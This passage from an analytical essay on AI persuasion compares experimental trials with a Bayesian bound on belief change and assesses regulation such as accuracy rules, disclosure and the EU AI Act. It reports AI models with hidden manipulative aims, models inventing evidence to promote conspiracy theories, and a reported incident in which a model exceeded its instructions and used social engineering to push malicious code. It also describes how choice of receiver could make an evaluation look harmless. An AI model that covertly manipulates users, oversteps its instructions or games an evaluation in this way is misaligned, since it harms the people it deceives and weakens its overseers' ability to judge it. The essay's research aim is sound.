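The results don't show whether anyone's beliefs went beyond the cap. A Bayesian who starts at 40% can reach 50% or more up to 80% of the time, so many beliefs can flip without any error. The cap also depends on how far other people moved away from the AI's side, which counts of flipped and strengthened beliefs leave out. Most of the questions were about preferences, which have no correct answer to check against. A conversation can also provide more real information than six cards, and Akbulut and colleagues suggest this may explain the large effects in finance.

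The study provides better evidence about whether participants knew the AI's policy. They rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the chatbot had given them a "balanced and objective perspective". On policy topics, the average was 3.7 for the AI with only a hidden goal and 3.5 for the one told to manipulate. In finance, the averages were 3.6 and 3.5. Many participants thus seem to have thought a chatbot arguing for one side was fairly neutral. In health, where the AI had the least influence, the averages were 2.5 and 2.6.

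Influence that depends on such a mistake is manipulation under the definition used here, even if every sentence is true and none of the eight tactics appears. A search for manipulative tactics would miss it. Both versions of the AI concealed their goal, which might help explain why their effects were so similar.

### Detecting tactics and predicting belief change

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) found an even weaker link between manipulative language and its effects. In the study, 1,035 people in Britain and the United States asked GPT-4o for everyday advice on topics such as loneliness, investing and data privacy. In most conversations the model had a hidden aim. Some aims were helpful, and others were harmful, such as making the user dependent on the model. Participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

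The researchers then scored every conversation with existing methods for detecting manipulation, deception and unethical persuasion. Of nine scores, only a general rating of persuasiveness was related to how much people's beliefs changed (correlation 0.14). The other eight correlations were within 0.05 of zero. Shen and colleagues point out that the methods may still identify manipulative language, which they were designed to do. But a regulator couldn't use them to estimate how much influence a chatbot had.

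Asking language models to predict the change directly worked better. Four models predicted each participant's second rating from the conversation and the first rating. Their predicted changes correlated with the real ones at 0.38 to 0.46. The best model, GPT-4o, had a typical error of 20 points. Since the real changes had a standard deviation of about 22 points, always guessing the average change would have been nearly as accurate. Information about participants' personalities and backgrounds made little difference.

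Some models also erred consistently in one direction. On average, GPT-4o predicted about one point too little change and Llama-3.1-70B about three points too much. These errors are small compared with those for individual people, but they matter to a researcher who wants to know a chatbot's average effect. The models predicted how much people's beliefs would change, not how much they should have changed, so a 20-point change counts the same whether good evidence or a trick caused it.

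### Persuasion scores that assume a Bayesian receiver

Replacing people with language models makes it easy to run many trials, but the results depend heavily on which model plays the receiver. One example is Cheng and You's persuasion score, which is based on Bayesian persuasion. The receiver chooses one of seven stances, from "strongly oppose" (1) to "strongly support" (7), and the score is the average number of steps it moves towards the sender's side.

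With Llama-3.1-8B as the receiver, the best of seven senders, DeepSeek-R1, gained 0.23 steps with one message and the worst gained 0.01. When Cheng and You kept DeepSeek-R1 as the sender and changed the receiver, its gain rose to 0.71 with Qwen2.5-7B and 1.48 with Mistral-7B. Changing the receiver therefore affected the gain far more than changing the sender did. A developer could make a persuasive model look harmless by testing it on a receiver that is hard to persuade.

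Some of these gains are too large for the theory behind the score. Suppose the seven stances cover equal ranges of belief, so that a receiver at 50% chooses stance 4 and one at 57% chooses stance 5. The sender does best to bring a Bayesian from 50% to 57% as often as possible, which is seven times in eight, and leave her at 0% the rest of the time. Her average stance is then

7/8 × 5 + 1/8 × 1 = 4.5

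The gain is half a step, and the same calculation gives less than one step for any other prior. More rounds of messages don't raise this limit for a Bayesian. Yet DeepSeek-R1 gained 1.48 steps with one message when Mistral-7B was the receiver, and 1.27 steps over three rounds when Llama-3.1-8B was. The limit assumes that the stances are evenly spaced and that receivers start from accurate priors, update correctly and judge the sender's policy correctly, so at least one of these assumptions must have failed. The score measures how far a particular receiver moves, which doesn't show that the movement is justified, even if the receiver is called Bayesian.

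### Receivers with known biases

A researcher could instead give each simulated receiver a known bias. Cheng and colleagues did this in their Old Bailey courtroom by writing the updating rule into the receiver's instructions. Large models changed their verdicts roughly as each rule predicts, but small ones often didn't. When large models were told to follow Bayes' rule, the order of the evidence still affected their verdicts too much.

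Training helped the small models. Cheng and colleagues rewarded three of them for giving the belief that the assigned rule implied, then tested them on 150 cases in which the bias was either very strong or almost absent. Llama-3.1-8B's average error fell from 24 percentage points to 17.5. After training, the other two were still wrong by 17 and 23 points. These errors exceed many of the biases the models were supposed to imitate. For example, a person with a β of 0.7 ends only six points short of the right answer after seeing one red ball.

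There is some evidence that the rules help language models imitate real decisions. Cheng and colleagues estimated α and β from the verdicts in 446 sessions of the court, covering more than 56,000 cases. The stronger models matched the real verdicts roughly 4.7% to 9.1% better with these values than with only a written description of the judge. But a verdict is a yes or no, so a model can match it without matching the judge's belief.

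In the examples that Cheng and colleagues examined, persuaders trained on varied receivers explained causes more clearly, anticipated objections and took more care with weak evidence. A Bayesian receiver might also respond to some of these changes, so the 2.5% to 12% gain from this training doesn't show that the models learned to exploit biases.

Simulated receivers may be more useful for checking measures of manipulation than for replacing people. Because the researcher chooses the updating rule, she can calculate what the receiver should believe and how far its bias will move it from that belief. She could run the same persuader against a Bayesian receiver and one that ignores missing documents, then check whether a proposed measure distinguishes them. In the document example, average belief across all claims would distinguish them, but the movement test would not.

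## What do trials of AI persuaders show when read against the cap?

In trials, AI systems have raised people's average belief in claims that were nearly all false. That couldn't happen to Bayesians who knew how the AI chose its messages. These people therefore either updated wrongly or misjudged the AI, and the trials don't show which. Most trials measure opinions, which the cap doesn't cover. Researchers also disagree about how much of the effect persists outside the laboratory.

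### AI against debaters and canvassers

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with skilled, well-paid human persuaders. Over four experiments, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI. In the first three experiments, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten British policy proposals, talked for about 14 minutes with a partner who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

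Relative to the control group, the AI systems raised agreement by about 13 points, more than any group of people did:

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the proposals themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. This coaching narrowed the AI's lead from 6.0 points to 4.1, measured against the AI's results in the same experiment.

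The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it supplies. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of about 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims.

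In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI increased the average gift by 21 pence over the control group's. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased it by about 7 pence, so the AI was more than three times as effective.

### What these results say about the cap

These results don't show that anyone's beliefs exceeded the cap. The trials measured donations and agreement with policies, not the probability people assigned to a fact. The persuaders also argued only in favour of proposals that the debaters had picked as easy to defend. If the arguments for those ten proposals are better than most people realise, an honest and complete account would also have raised support.

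Participants' sense that a partner had "lied or made things up" had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were false. A Bayesian who can't recognise false claims can still protect herself by discounting every claim according to how often such partners are wrong. But she will then trust the least accurate partners too much, like the judge who can't tell honest prosecutors from scheming ones.

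People also apparently did something between averaging evidence and multiplying it. Going from 12 claims to 37 raised the AI's effect from about 10 points to about 14. The extra 25 claims would have added nothing if people averaged claims of equal strength. But the effect should have grown much more if they treated every claim as independent evidence, because if 12 equal claims take someone from 50% to 60%, 37 would take her to 78%. The comparison is rough, since the ratings weren't probabilities and the later claims may have been weaker or overlapped with earlier ones.

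Hackenburg and colleagues offer two other explanations. More claims may give each person a better chance of hearing one that persuades them, or people may take a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case. Judging a case by the number of arguments makes some sense with a human opponent, who tends to run out of things to say for a bad cause. An AI can produce dozens of claims for either side, so the length of its list is much weaker evidence that its case is strong.

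Most of the change had faded by September 2026, when 2,782 participants rated the proposals again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, and the remaining 0.4 could be due to chance. The effect on donations was no longer detectable either.

A Bayesian's beliefs don't move in a predictable direction. If these ratings had been probabilities, a predictable return of 11 points would mean that people had moved too far at first or had later forgotten what persuaded them. Forgetting also departs from the Bayesian model, but it doesn't imply that the original change was a mistake.

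### Raising belief in conspiracy theories

A better test of the cap uses claims that are true or false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Only people whose rating was between 25 and 75 took part. Participants then talked with an AI that was randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory, and rated the theory again. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, with the rest in between.

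The first of four experiments used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, and the second used the standard version. In both, the AI had permission to invent evidence. In the third, the standard version was told to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The fourth tested newer models, again with permission to invent evidence.

| AI | Change when arguing for | Change when arguing against | False claims when arguing for |
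|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 27% |
| GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |

The newer models' persuasiveness had little to do with how often they made false claims. Claude raised belief the most of the three and had the lowest share of false claims. A fourth new model, GPT-5.2, mostly argued against the conspiracy theories even when instructed to promote them, and belief fell by 14 points.

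On some measures, arguments against a theory had larger effects than arguments for one. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard arguments against a theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for one. In the fourth experiment, people drafted a social media post and said how likely they were to share it. Arguments against a theory cut the share who would post in its favour by 24 percentage points. Arguments for it raised that share by less than 9 points with every model, and the increases could be due to chance.

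### Why a rise in false beliefs matters

When a claim is false, a Bayesian who knows the sender's policy can't become more confident of it on average, whatever she believed at the start. Here, the AI was assigned a side at random, so its side was no evidence about the theory, and participants could see at once which side it was taking. This result should therefore hold within each group separately. In the group that heard arguments for the theories, average belief should have stayed the same or fallen, but in the first experiment it rose by 13.6 points.

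The few theories that weren't clearly false can't explain this, because they made up at most 11% of the total in any experiment. Even if all of them were true and belief in each had risen from 25 to 100, they would have contributed only about 8 of the 13.6 points. Another explanation is possible because most theories can be false in several ways, and belief in a false claim can rise on average when it is false in one particular way. But that would have to happen across theories as different as the moon landing hoax and chemtrails.

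The 12.1-point fall in the other group doesn't prove the same thing. Participants started at an average of 55 for theories that were nearly all false, so good evidence should have lowered their belief, and by much more than 12 points if it was conclusive. Some of them may have reasoned badly and still reached a more accurate belief, but we can't tell that from the average.

People in the first group must therefore have updated wrongly, or been wrong about how the AI chose its messages. (Someone who uses the rating scale for something other than probability could also produce a rise, but the scale ran from "definitely false" to "definitely true", so this seems a minor problem.)

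### Biased updating or a misjudged AI?

Simple overinference is an unlikely explanation. Suppose the AI always finds convincing evidence when a theory is true, and finds equally convincing evidence for a share x of the false ones. When it finds none, the user knows the theory is false. If she knows x and overinfers by β, her average belief in the false theories is

x × o / (o + x^β)

where o is her prior odds. No other signal gives a higher maximum. For someone who starts at 55%, a β of 2 isn't enough to produce any rise at all, whatever x is. For someone who starts at 25%, it allows a rise of about 4 points. To get from 55% to 69%, as the average participant did, β would have to be about 7, far higher than anything Augenblick and colleagues found with cards.

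Correlation neglect could produce an effect that large, because treating seven copies of one message as independent evidence is the same as a β of 7. In the first experiment, the AI made about 13 substantive factual claims per conversation, many of which presumably supported each other.

A mistaken view of the AI explains the rise more easily. Suppose a user ignores the arguments entirely and notices only which side the AI takes. If she thinks it takes the right side 64% of the time, she will go from 55% to 69%:

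(0.55 / 0.45) × (0.64 / 0.36) ≈ 2.2, or odds of about 69 to 31

The AI promoted conspiracy theories half the time and argued against them the other half. The consent form warned participants that some information might be inaccurate. But they rated the AI about as unbiased when it promoted the theories as when it argued against them, and their trust in AI rose after either kind of conversation.

The accuracy instruction narrows the possible explanations a little, because it removed most of the invented evidence but not the rise in belief. The AI didn't try to promote the theory in 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to, and belief fell by 14 points in those. In the rest, belief still rose by nearly 8 points. A person would respond this way if she took true statements at face value without asking why the AI chose them, or if she did ask but assumed the selection was fair.

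Correction worked well in the short run. After the first experiment, participants read that the AI might have used false information, then talked to another AI that rebutted its false claims. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. If people had been misled about the AI's policy, learning the policy should have undone the damage, and the rebuttal should have lowered their belief further. But people who update badly could have shown the same drop, because strong evidence moves them too. Since everyone got both the disclosure and the rebuttal, the result doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

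Other experiments with disclosure had mixed results. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found that seeing a chatbot's instructions halved its effect. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the AI's goal, but only 3.3 points when the interface pointed out manipulative tactics during the conversation. But *Just the Facts* (2026), by Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, found that telling participants in advance that an AI would try to talk them out of a conspiracy theory did not detectably change the AI's effect. Of the variations tested in that paper, only instructing the AI to argue without facts clearly weakened its effect.

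These findings are compatible. Someone who learns that an AI is trying to persuade her has little reason to discount arguments that are mostly sound, as arguments against conspiracy theories usually are. She has more reason to discount the AI's arguments if she also learns that they rely on manipulative tactics. But the warnings may have done more than correct a mistaken view of the AI, because a note that appears beside each dubious message is also an argument against that message.

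To separate the explanations, researchers would have to ask people how likely they think the AI would be to send the same messages if the claim were false, and compare their final beliefs with what Bayes' rule implies. None of the trials of AI persuaders described here did this. Costello and colleagues came closest, with a truth rating that resembles a probability, but they didn't measure what participants believed about the AI's policy. α and β remain unknown for people talking to an AI persuader.

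### Harmful advice

People also depart from the model if a bad adviser leads them to choose worse on average, because a Bayesian with an accurate prior who knows an adviser's policy can't expect to choose worse after listening to it. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people hypothetical decisions about purchases or about emotional problems such as conflicts with others. Each decision had one option that the researchers considered best and three that they considered harmful. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an AI and rated them again. One AI was neutral, a second had a hidden aim of promoting a harmful option, and a third had the same aim plus a set of psychological tactics.

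| Outcome | Neutral AI | AI with a hidden aim | AI with a hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial: switched to a harmful option | 28% | 61% | 60% |
| Financial: switched to the best option | 32% | 5% | 4% |
| Emotional: switched to a harmful option | 13% | 42% | 42% |
| Emotional: switched to the best option | 28% | 12% | 13% |

The abstract gives 36% instead of 28% for the neutral AI in financial decisions, which would make the effect smaller but still large. Some people may also have switched from one harmful option to another. But people with either manipulative AI ended up rating the best options lower, and the harmful options it promoted higher, than people with the neutral AI did.

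If the researchers judged the options correctly, Bayesian receivers who knew the AI's aim would be unlikely to let its advice steer them away from the best option so often. Most participants probably didn't know its aim. Between 76% and 87% of participants found the manipulative AIs helpful. In the financial scenarios, only 13% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive when the AI used no psychological tactics, and 29% did when it used them. The tactics added little to how often people switched options, much as in the policy conversations in the Google DeepMind study.

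This trial was small, and nobody lost any money. The "best" option is also partly a matter of opinion when preferences differ. In Salvi and colleagues' bookshop experiments, participants could give up their chosen book for a dollar, and those the chatbot had influenced valued their choices at least as much as the others did. That suggests they hadn't simply given in to the chatbot, although they hadn't read the books yet.

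### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

All the experiments so far put people into a conversation that the researchers had designed. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment in which 3,160 people had access to a chatbot for eight weeks. One group's chatbot covertly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had the ordinary chatbot and then a single conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them.

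The covert chatbot moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. On a question with two possible answers, the effect was 1 percentage point for the covert chatbot and 21 for the open conversation.

The experiment doesn't test the cap either, since it measured attitudes to a policy rather than probabilities. Even if it had measured probabilities, the average belief across all participants might not have changed, because the chatbot pushed supporters one way and opponents the other. The experiment does provide an estimate of how much influence an AI has in ordinary use, which no theorem about a single conversation can provide.

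### Two readings of the gap

Laboratory trials may exaggerate the danger. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, since a chatbot can't force its users to have an openly persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency has access to superhuman persuasion, its effects should be visible by now, and finds no evidence of them. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, accepts that AI can persuade but expects turning that ability into influence to be harder. Hackenburg and colleagues themselves point out that it is hard to get 14 minutes of sustained attention from unpaid people.

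The effects fade over time, which supports this reading. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study by Hackenburg and others, 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) found a slower decline, from 0.363 points on its scale to 0.206 after five weeks. In the newer study, 14% remained after five to ten months, so a single conversation months before an election would probably do little.

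On the other reading, the field experiment shows only that one cautious form of persuasion is weak. Its participants weren't unusually resistant, because the open conversation had a large effect on people from the same pool. The covert chatbot could try to persuade people only when an economic policy came up, and many people seldom discuss that subject with a chatbot. Hiding its purpose may also have weakened its arguments, as it seems to have done in the bookshop experiments. The open conversation probably also benefited from coming after the weeks of ordinary use, because its effect had less time to fade.

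The covert result therefore depends on both how often the chatbot had a chance to persuade and how much each attempt achieved. If chances were rare, the average could greatly understate the effect on people who talk to a chatbot about politics every day, and a chatbot that can raise the subject itself could also have a larger effect. If chances were common, covert persuasion must be weak, and letting the chatbot raise the subject would probably add little.

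Tadepalli's argument from silence is also weaker than it looks, because campaigns are only starting to use the technology. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, from October 2026, reports that campaigns are experimenting with AI text messages, mostly to hear from more voters and only sometimes to persuade them. An effect of one percentage point would be very hard to see in an election result, though it could decide a close election.

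Changes in opinion and behaviour don't always go together. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), also by Hackenburg and others, found that conversations with an AI increased the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points. But the AI models and strategies that changed attitudes most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures. The cap applies to beliefs, so it can't limit a persuader who gets someone to sign without changing what she believes.

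The evidence favours the first reading for mass persuasion by a chatbot that people use for other things. It is much less reassuring about long conversations that people enter willingly, or about attempts to persuade particular individuals. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), published in December by the UK government's AI Security Institute, summarises two years of work covering dozens of studies and more than 80,000 participants. It reports that AI can outperform human experts in short text conversations. This doesn't independently confirm Hackenburg and colleagues' result, because the institute funded their study and employs several of them.

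The institute also describes an incident from the summer of 2026 in which a model went beyond its instructions while trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge. Among other things, it used social engineering to try to get the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. Average effects on public opinion are a poor guide to a case like this, where the persuader needs to convince only one person and can try others if the first refuses. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the persuader would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts.

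## Which limits on persuasive AI still work when people are not Bayesian?

Limits on what an AI may do protect biased people better than measures that rely on them to correct for its behaviour. If an AI refuses to argue for false conclusions, even a user who believes everything it tells her is fairly safe from them. If it can send only a few messages, she can't count the same evidence many times over. Accuracy rules and disclosure are weaker because she still has to infer what the AI left out, and many people in experiments failed to do that even when they knew how the evidence was selected. European rules and company policies on manipulation mostly cover how much an AI changes beliefs and behaviour, and seldom include tests of whether it does so through people's errors.

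### Accuracy rules

The average-belief cap holds even if the sender lies, because a Bayesian who knows the sender's policy allows for the lies. An accuracy rule helps people who take statements at face value, because it brings the real signal closer to the one they imagine. But they may also wrongly assume that they are seeing a fair sample of the evidence, and the rule doesn't prevent that mistake.

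Suppose every defendant's file contains ten independent facts. Each fact points to guilt with probability 60% if the defendant is guilty and 40% if he is innocent. The prosecutor may not lie, but he shows the judge only the incriminating facts, and she doesn't think about the others. Each fact multiplies her odds of guilt by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so three are enough for her to convict:

3/7 × 1.5³ ≈ 1.4

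At least three such facts appear in the files of 83% of the innocent defendants. The prosecutor therefore gets 88% of all defendants convicted without making a false statement, above the cap of 60%. If each file held twenty facts, he could get more than 99% of the innocent convicted.

A duty to show the whole file would work much better. The judge would then convict only if at least seven of the ten facts were incriminating, which would be true for about 5% of innocent defendants. American prosecutors have a duty of this kind. Such a duty is harder to impose on a chatbot, because nobody can list every fact that bears on an open question. A workable version might require the AI to give the best evidence against its own side.

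Telling GPT-4o to be accurate removed about two thirds of the rise in conspiracy beliefs. Costello and colleagues found that belief in the theories still rose in the quarter of conversations where the AI's claims were most accurate, by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points in the first three experiments. The AI could mislead people by stressing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. A fact-checker who examines one claim at a time will not catch this, or a misleading interpretation of accurate data, such as a well-fitting story about when a company's luck changed.

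A rule that an AI may argue only for conclusions the evidence supports goes further. A user who trusts whichever side the AI takes will then usually be right, even if she knows nothing about Bayes' rule. GPT-5.2 tried to promote the theories in only 21% of the conversations where it was instructed to, and belief in them fell. But the rule works only when the AI can identify the right answer, so it can't settle questions that are still open or that depend on people's values. It also protects people only from models that follow it, and the other three new models that Costello and colleagues tested mostly followed instructions to promote the theories.

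### Disclosure and warnings

Disclosure is meant to restore the assumption that the receiver knows the signal, but how far it does so depends on what people learn. In the trials, warnings about an AI's aim and labels that only identified AI content had little or no detectable effect. Showing Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants a chatbot's full instructions halved its influence on them, and notes that pointed out manipulative tactics cut another AI's influence by nearly four fifths.

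These experiments differed in topic and design, so the ranking is rough, but it makes sense because someone who knows only an AI's aim can't tell how much to discount its arguments. In the earlier example, where the AI argues for every claim and shows a document when it has one, a user who knows its aim will rightly ignore which side it takes. But she also needs to know how often true and false claims have documents to see that a missing document should lower her belief from 50% to 20%.

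A warning can also make people distrust everything, including good advice. A useful warning has to reduce belief in false claims more than in true ones, so researchers should test it on both. Corrections of specific claims seem to do this. In the fourth experiment by Costello and colleagues, a second conversation reversed the effect of arguments for conspiracy theories but preserved the effect of arguments against them.

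Even complete disclosure does not correct errors in updating. The judge with a β of 2 knew the prosecutor's whole plan, and Enke's participants knew the selection rule, but this knowledge did not prevent errors. Disclosure is enough only for people who reason correctly once they know the policy.

People may learn something from using AI that they don't learn from a notice. Across four experiments, Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent users were harder to persuade. This is a correlation, and people who are hard to persuade may use AI more for other reasons.

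### Limits on messages and coordinated accounts

A receiver may know how accurate each source is but not how the sources are connected. Levy and colleagues cite a *Guardian* investigation of Facebook campaigns for a no-deal Brexit that looked like separate grassroots movements. The campaigns had spent as much as £1 million on advertising and shared an administrator who worked for the lobbying firm CTF Partners.

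Labels showing that messages share a source could help, as drawing attention to the separate readings did in Enke and Zimmermann's experiment. But if people only partly discount the copies, a sender can make up for it by sending more, so a label has to make people count all the copies as one message. A platform could do this for them by grouping the posts, or it could remove the accounts, as Facebook tries to do with what it calls "coordinated inauthentic behaviour".

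Grouping accounts doesn't help with a single chatbot that supplies dozens of claims by itself. A limit on length might, because the AI lost its lead over coached debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues held it to the debaters' length and speed. But a length limit would restrict honest corrections as much as manipulation, and people who are wrong about something may need a lot of information to change their minds.

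Regulators could also restrict personalisation. In theory this should matter, because a prosecutor who can't tell sceptical judges from credulous ones convicts 43% of defendants instead of 59%. The evidence is mixed. Akbulut and colleagues cite one study in which messages tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive, and another in which personalisation had only small effects and the amount of factual information mattered more.

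### A replacement for the cap

If people overinfer by a limited amount, a weaker bound can replace the Bayesian one. Let o be the receiver's prior odds for a claim and T the higher odds at which she acts. Suppose that she knows the signal, gives her prior its full weight (α = 1) and never has a β above some ceiling B. A message with likelihood ratio I can then persuade her only if

I ≥ (T/o)^(1/B)

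Every persuasive message must therefore be at least that many times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false. Added together, the probabilities of the persuasive messages can't exceed 1 when the claim is true. So

P(she is persuaded | claim is false) ≤ (o/T)^(1/B)

When B is 1, this is the Bayesian limit on false claims. For a single message, β can vary with the strength of the evidence, as it did in the card experiments, as long as it stays below the ceiling.

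Someone who gives a claim a 10% chance and acts on it only at 90% has prior odds (o) of 1/9 and requires odds (T) of 9, so o/T is 1/81. If she updates by Bayes' rule, a sender can persuade her of the claim when it is false at most 1.2% of the time. If β is at most 2, the bound rises to 11%.

Under base-rate neglect, the bound requires a second assumption, a minimum value for α. If that minimum is 0.6, the bound rises from 11% to 17%. The 17% bound holds for only one update, and the sender can cause more updates by sending the empty messages that Kobayashi studied. With enough of them, the bound rises to 33%.

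Correlation neglect does far more damage. If the receiver treats m coordinated messages as independent, she in effect applies her β to each of them, and the bound becomes

(o/T)^(1/(m × B))

As m grows, the exponent shrinks towards zero and the bound approaches 1, however low the ceiling on β is. This table gives the bound for the same person, with α back at 1:

| Messages she counts as independent | β of at most 1 | β of at most 2 |
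|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | 11% |
| 3 | 23% | 48% |
| 10 | 64% | 80% |
| 100 | 96% | 98% |

Plain copying, which Levy and colleagues use when the sender wants the same belief in every state, is the worst case here too. To persuade the receiver, the m likelihood ratios must have a geometric mean of at least K = (T/o)^(1/(m × B)). Their ordinary average must then be at least K too, because it is never smaller than the geometric mean. But when the claim is false, each source's ratio has an expected value of at most 1, so the average of the ratios does too, however the messages are coordinated. A positive quantity with an expected value of at most 1 reaches K with probability at most 1/K, so the chance of persuading the receiver of a false claim is at most 1/K.

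A regulator who thought β might be as high as 2 and wanted to keep the chance of success below one half could therefore allow only three messages. The AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' debates made about 37 factual claims per conversation. People don't seem to treat every claim as independent evidence, so the bound is probably too pessimistic for ordinary conversations. But the bound exists only if there is some limit on how many messages people count separately.

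The bound has other limitations. With several messages, it holds only if β is the same for favourable and unfavourable evidence, because someone who ignores unwelcome messages can be badly misled without any copying. Someone who neglects selection, or lets the sender interpret the evidence for her, starts with the wrong likelihood ratios. Nobody has measured β for persuasive prose, so a regulator would have to guess the ceiling. The bound would be easiest to apply where messages have known error rates, as medical tests do.

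### Opposing persuaders

Another approach is to let persuaders limit each other by competing. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), as summarised by Levy and colleagues, showed that competition among senders gives rational receivers more information.

Suppose that in the courtroom example a defence lawyer can commission investigations too. If the judge is unsure but would convict, the defence gains by revealing the truth, because some of the defendants are innocent. If she is unsure but would acquit, the prosecutor gains by revealing it. So one side or the other wants to provide more evidence until she is certain.

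This argument still holds under some of the biases. In the Grether model, a judge with any positive β fully accepts conclusive proof, even if the judge neglects base rates. Conservative judges never become certain, but they still reach the right verdict if proof moves their belief past the threshold. Competition could therefore protect people who weigh evidence badly, as long as both sides can obtain proof and the receiver hears both.

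In Levy and colleagues' model of political campaigns, nobody can supply proof. Two rival campaigns each control half of n outlets, every outlet is right with probability a, and voters start at 50%. A rational voter knows both campaigns' plans and can work out the truth from the number of outlets on each side. A voter with correlation neglect follows the majority. Each campaign then varies its number of favourable outlets unpredictably, so that the other can't plan around it, and the voter is wrong with probability

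2n(1 − a)² / (n + 2)

The next table compares this with the error when one campaign controls all the outlets and when the outlets really are independent. Each outlet is right 60% of the time, and voters choose correctly when the outlets are evenly split.

| Number of outlets | One campaign | Two rival campaigns | Independent outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | 27% | 17% |
| 100 | 39% | 31% | 2% |

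Competition reduces errors, but by much less than real independence would. Adding outlets makes voters worse at choosing when campaigns control the outlets, and better when nobody does. The campaigns' efforts cancel out, so these voters' average belief stays at 50%. A researcher who checked only the cap would therefore find nothing wrong.

Committed supporters don't get even this much protection, because in the model they hear only their own side. With many outlets that are each right 60% of the time, their average belief in their side's position rises from 50% towards 90%. Someone who always asks the same chatbot is in a similar situation. Competition among AI companies can help her only if she hears from more than one of their models and those models don't share sources.

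In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's model, two opposed persuaders who explain the same evidence bring a receiver back to her prior, so she learns nothing from it. Costello and colleagues' corrections worked better, but the second AI had the last word, so the contest wasn't equal.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025. The ban covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The system must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate clause covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever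 is higher.

The European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 treat exploiting cognitive biases as a typical manipulative technique. They don't require the manipulation to be intentional, so the EU's ban on manipulative AI can cover a system that learned such techniques in training. On this reading, a chatbot that exploited correlation neglect could break the law if it caused enough harm.

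The law therefore comes close to the definition of manipulation used here, but it prescribes no way to measure manipulation. A trial with a control group can show that an AI led people to make decisions they would not otherwise have made, but honest evidence can have the same effect. To show that the AI impaired people's judgement, a regulator would need something like the tests described earlier, with true and false claims and a group that knows the AI's policy.

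The harm requirement creates two more difficulties. First, an assistant that took $5 from each of a million people by exploiting overinference might not significantly harm any of them, although the ban mentions harm to groups, so a regulator could perhaps add the losses together. Second, Akbulut and colleagues point out that researchers can't ethically cause serious harm in an experiment, and their own measures stop well short of it. A regulator who wants to act before people get hurt must therefore extrapolate from small, harmless effects.

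### The code of practice for general-purpose AI

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they meet the AI Act's requirements. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models. Harmful manipulation is one of four risks that signatories must always assess, along with cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This risk covers the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. Long conversations, and influence that people can't reasonably detect, are particular concerns.

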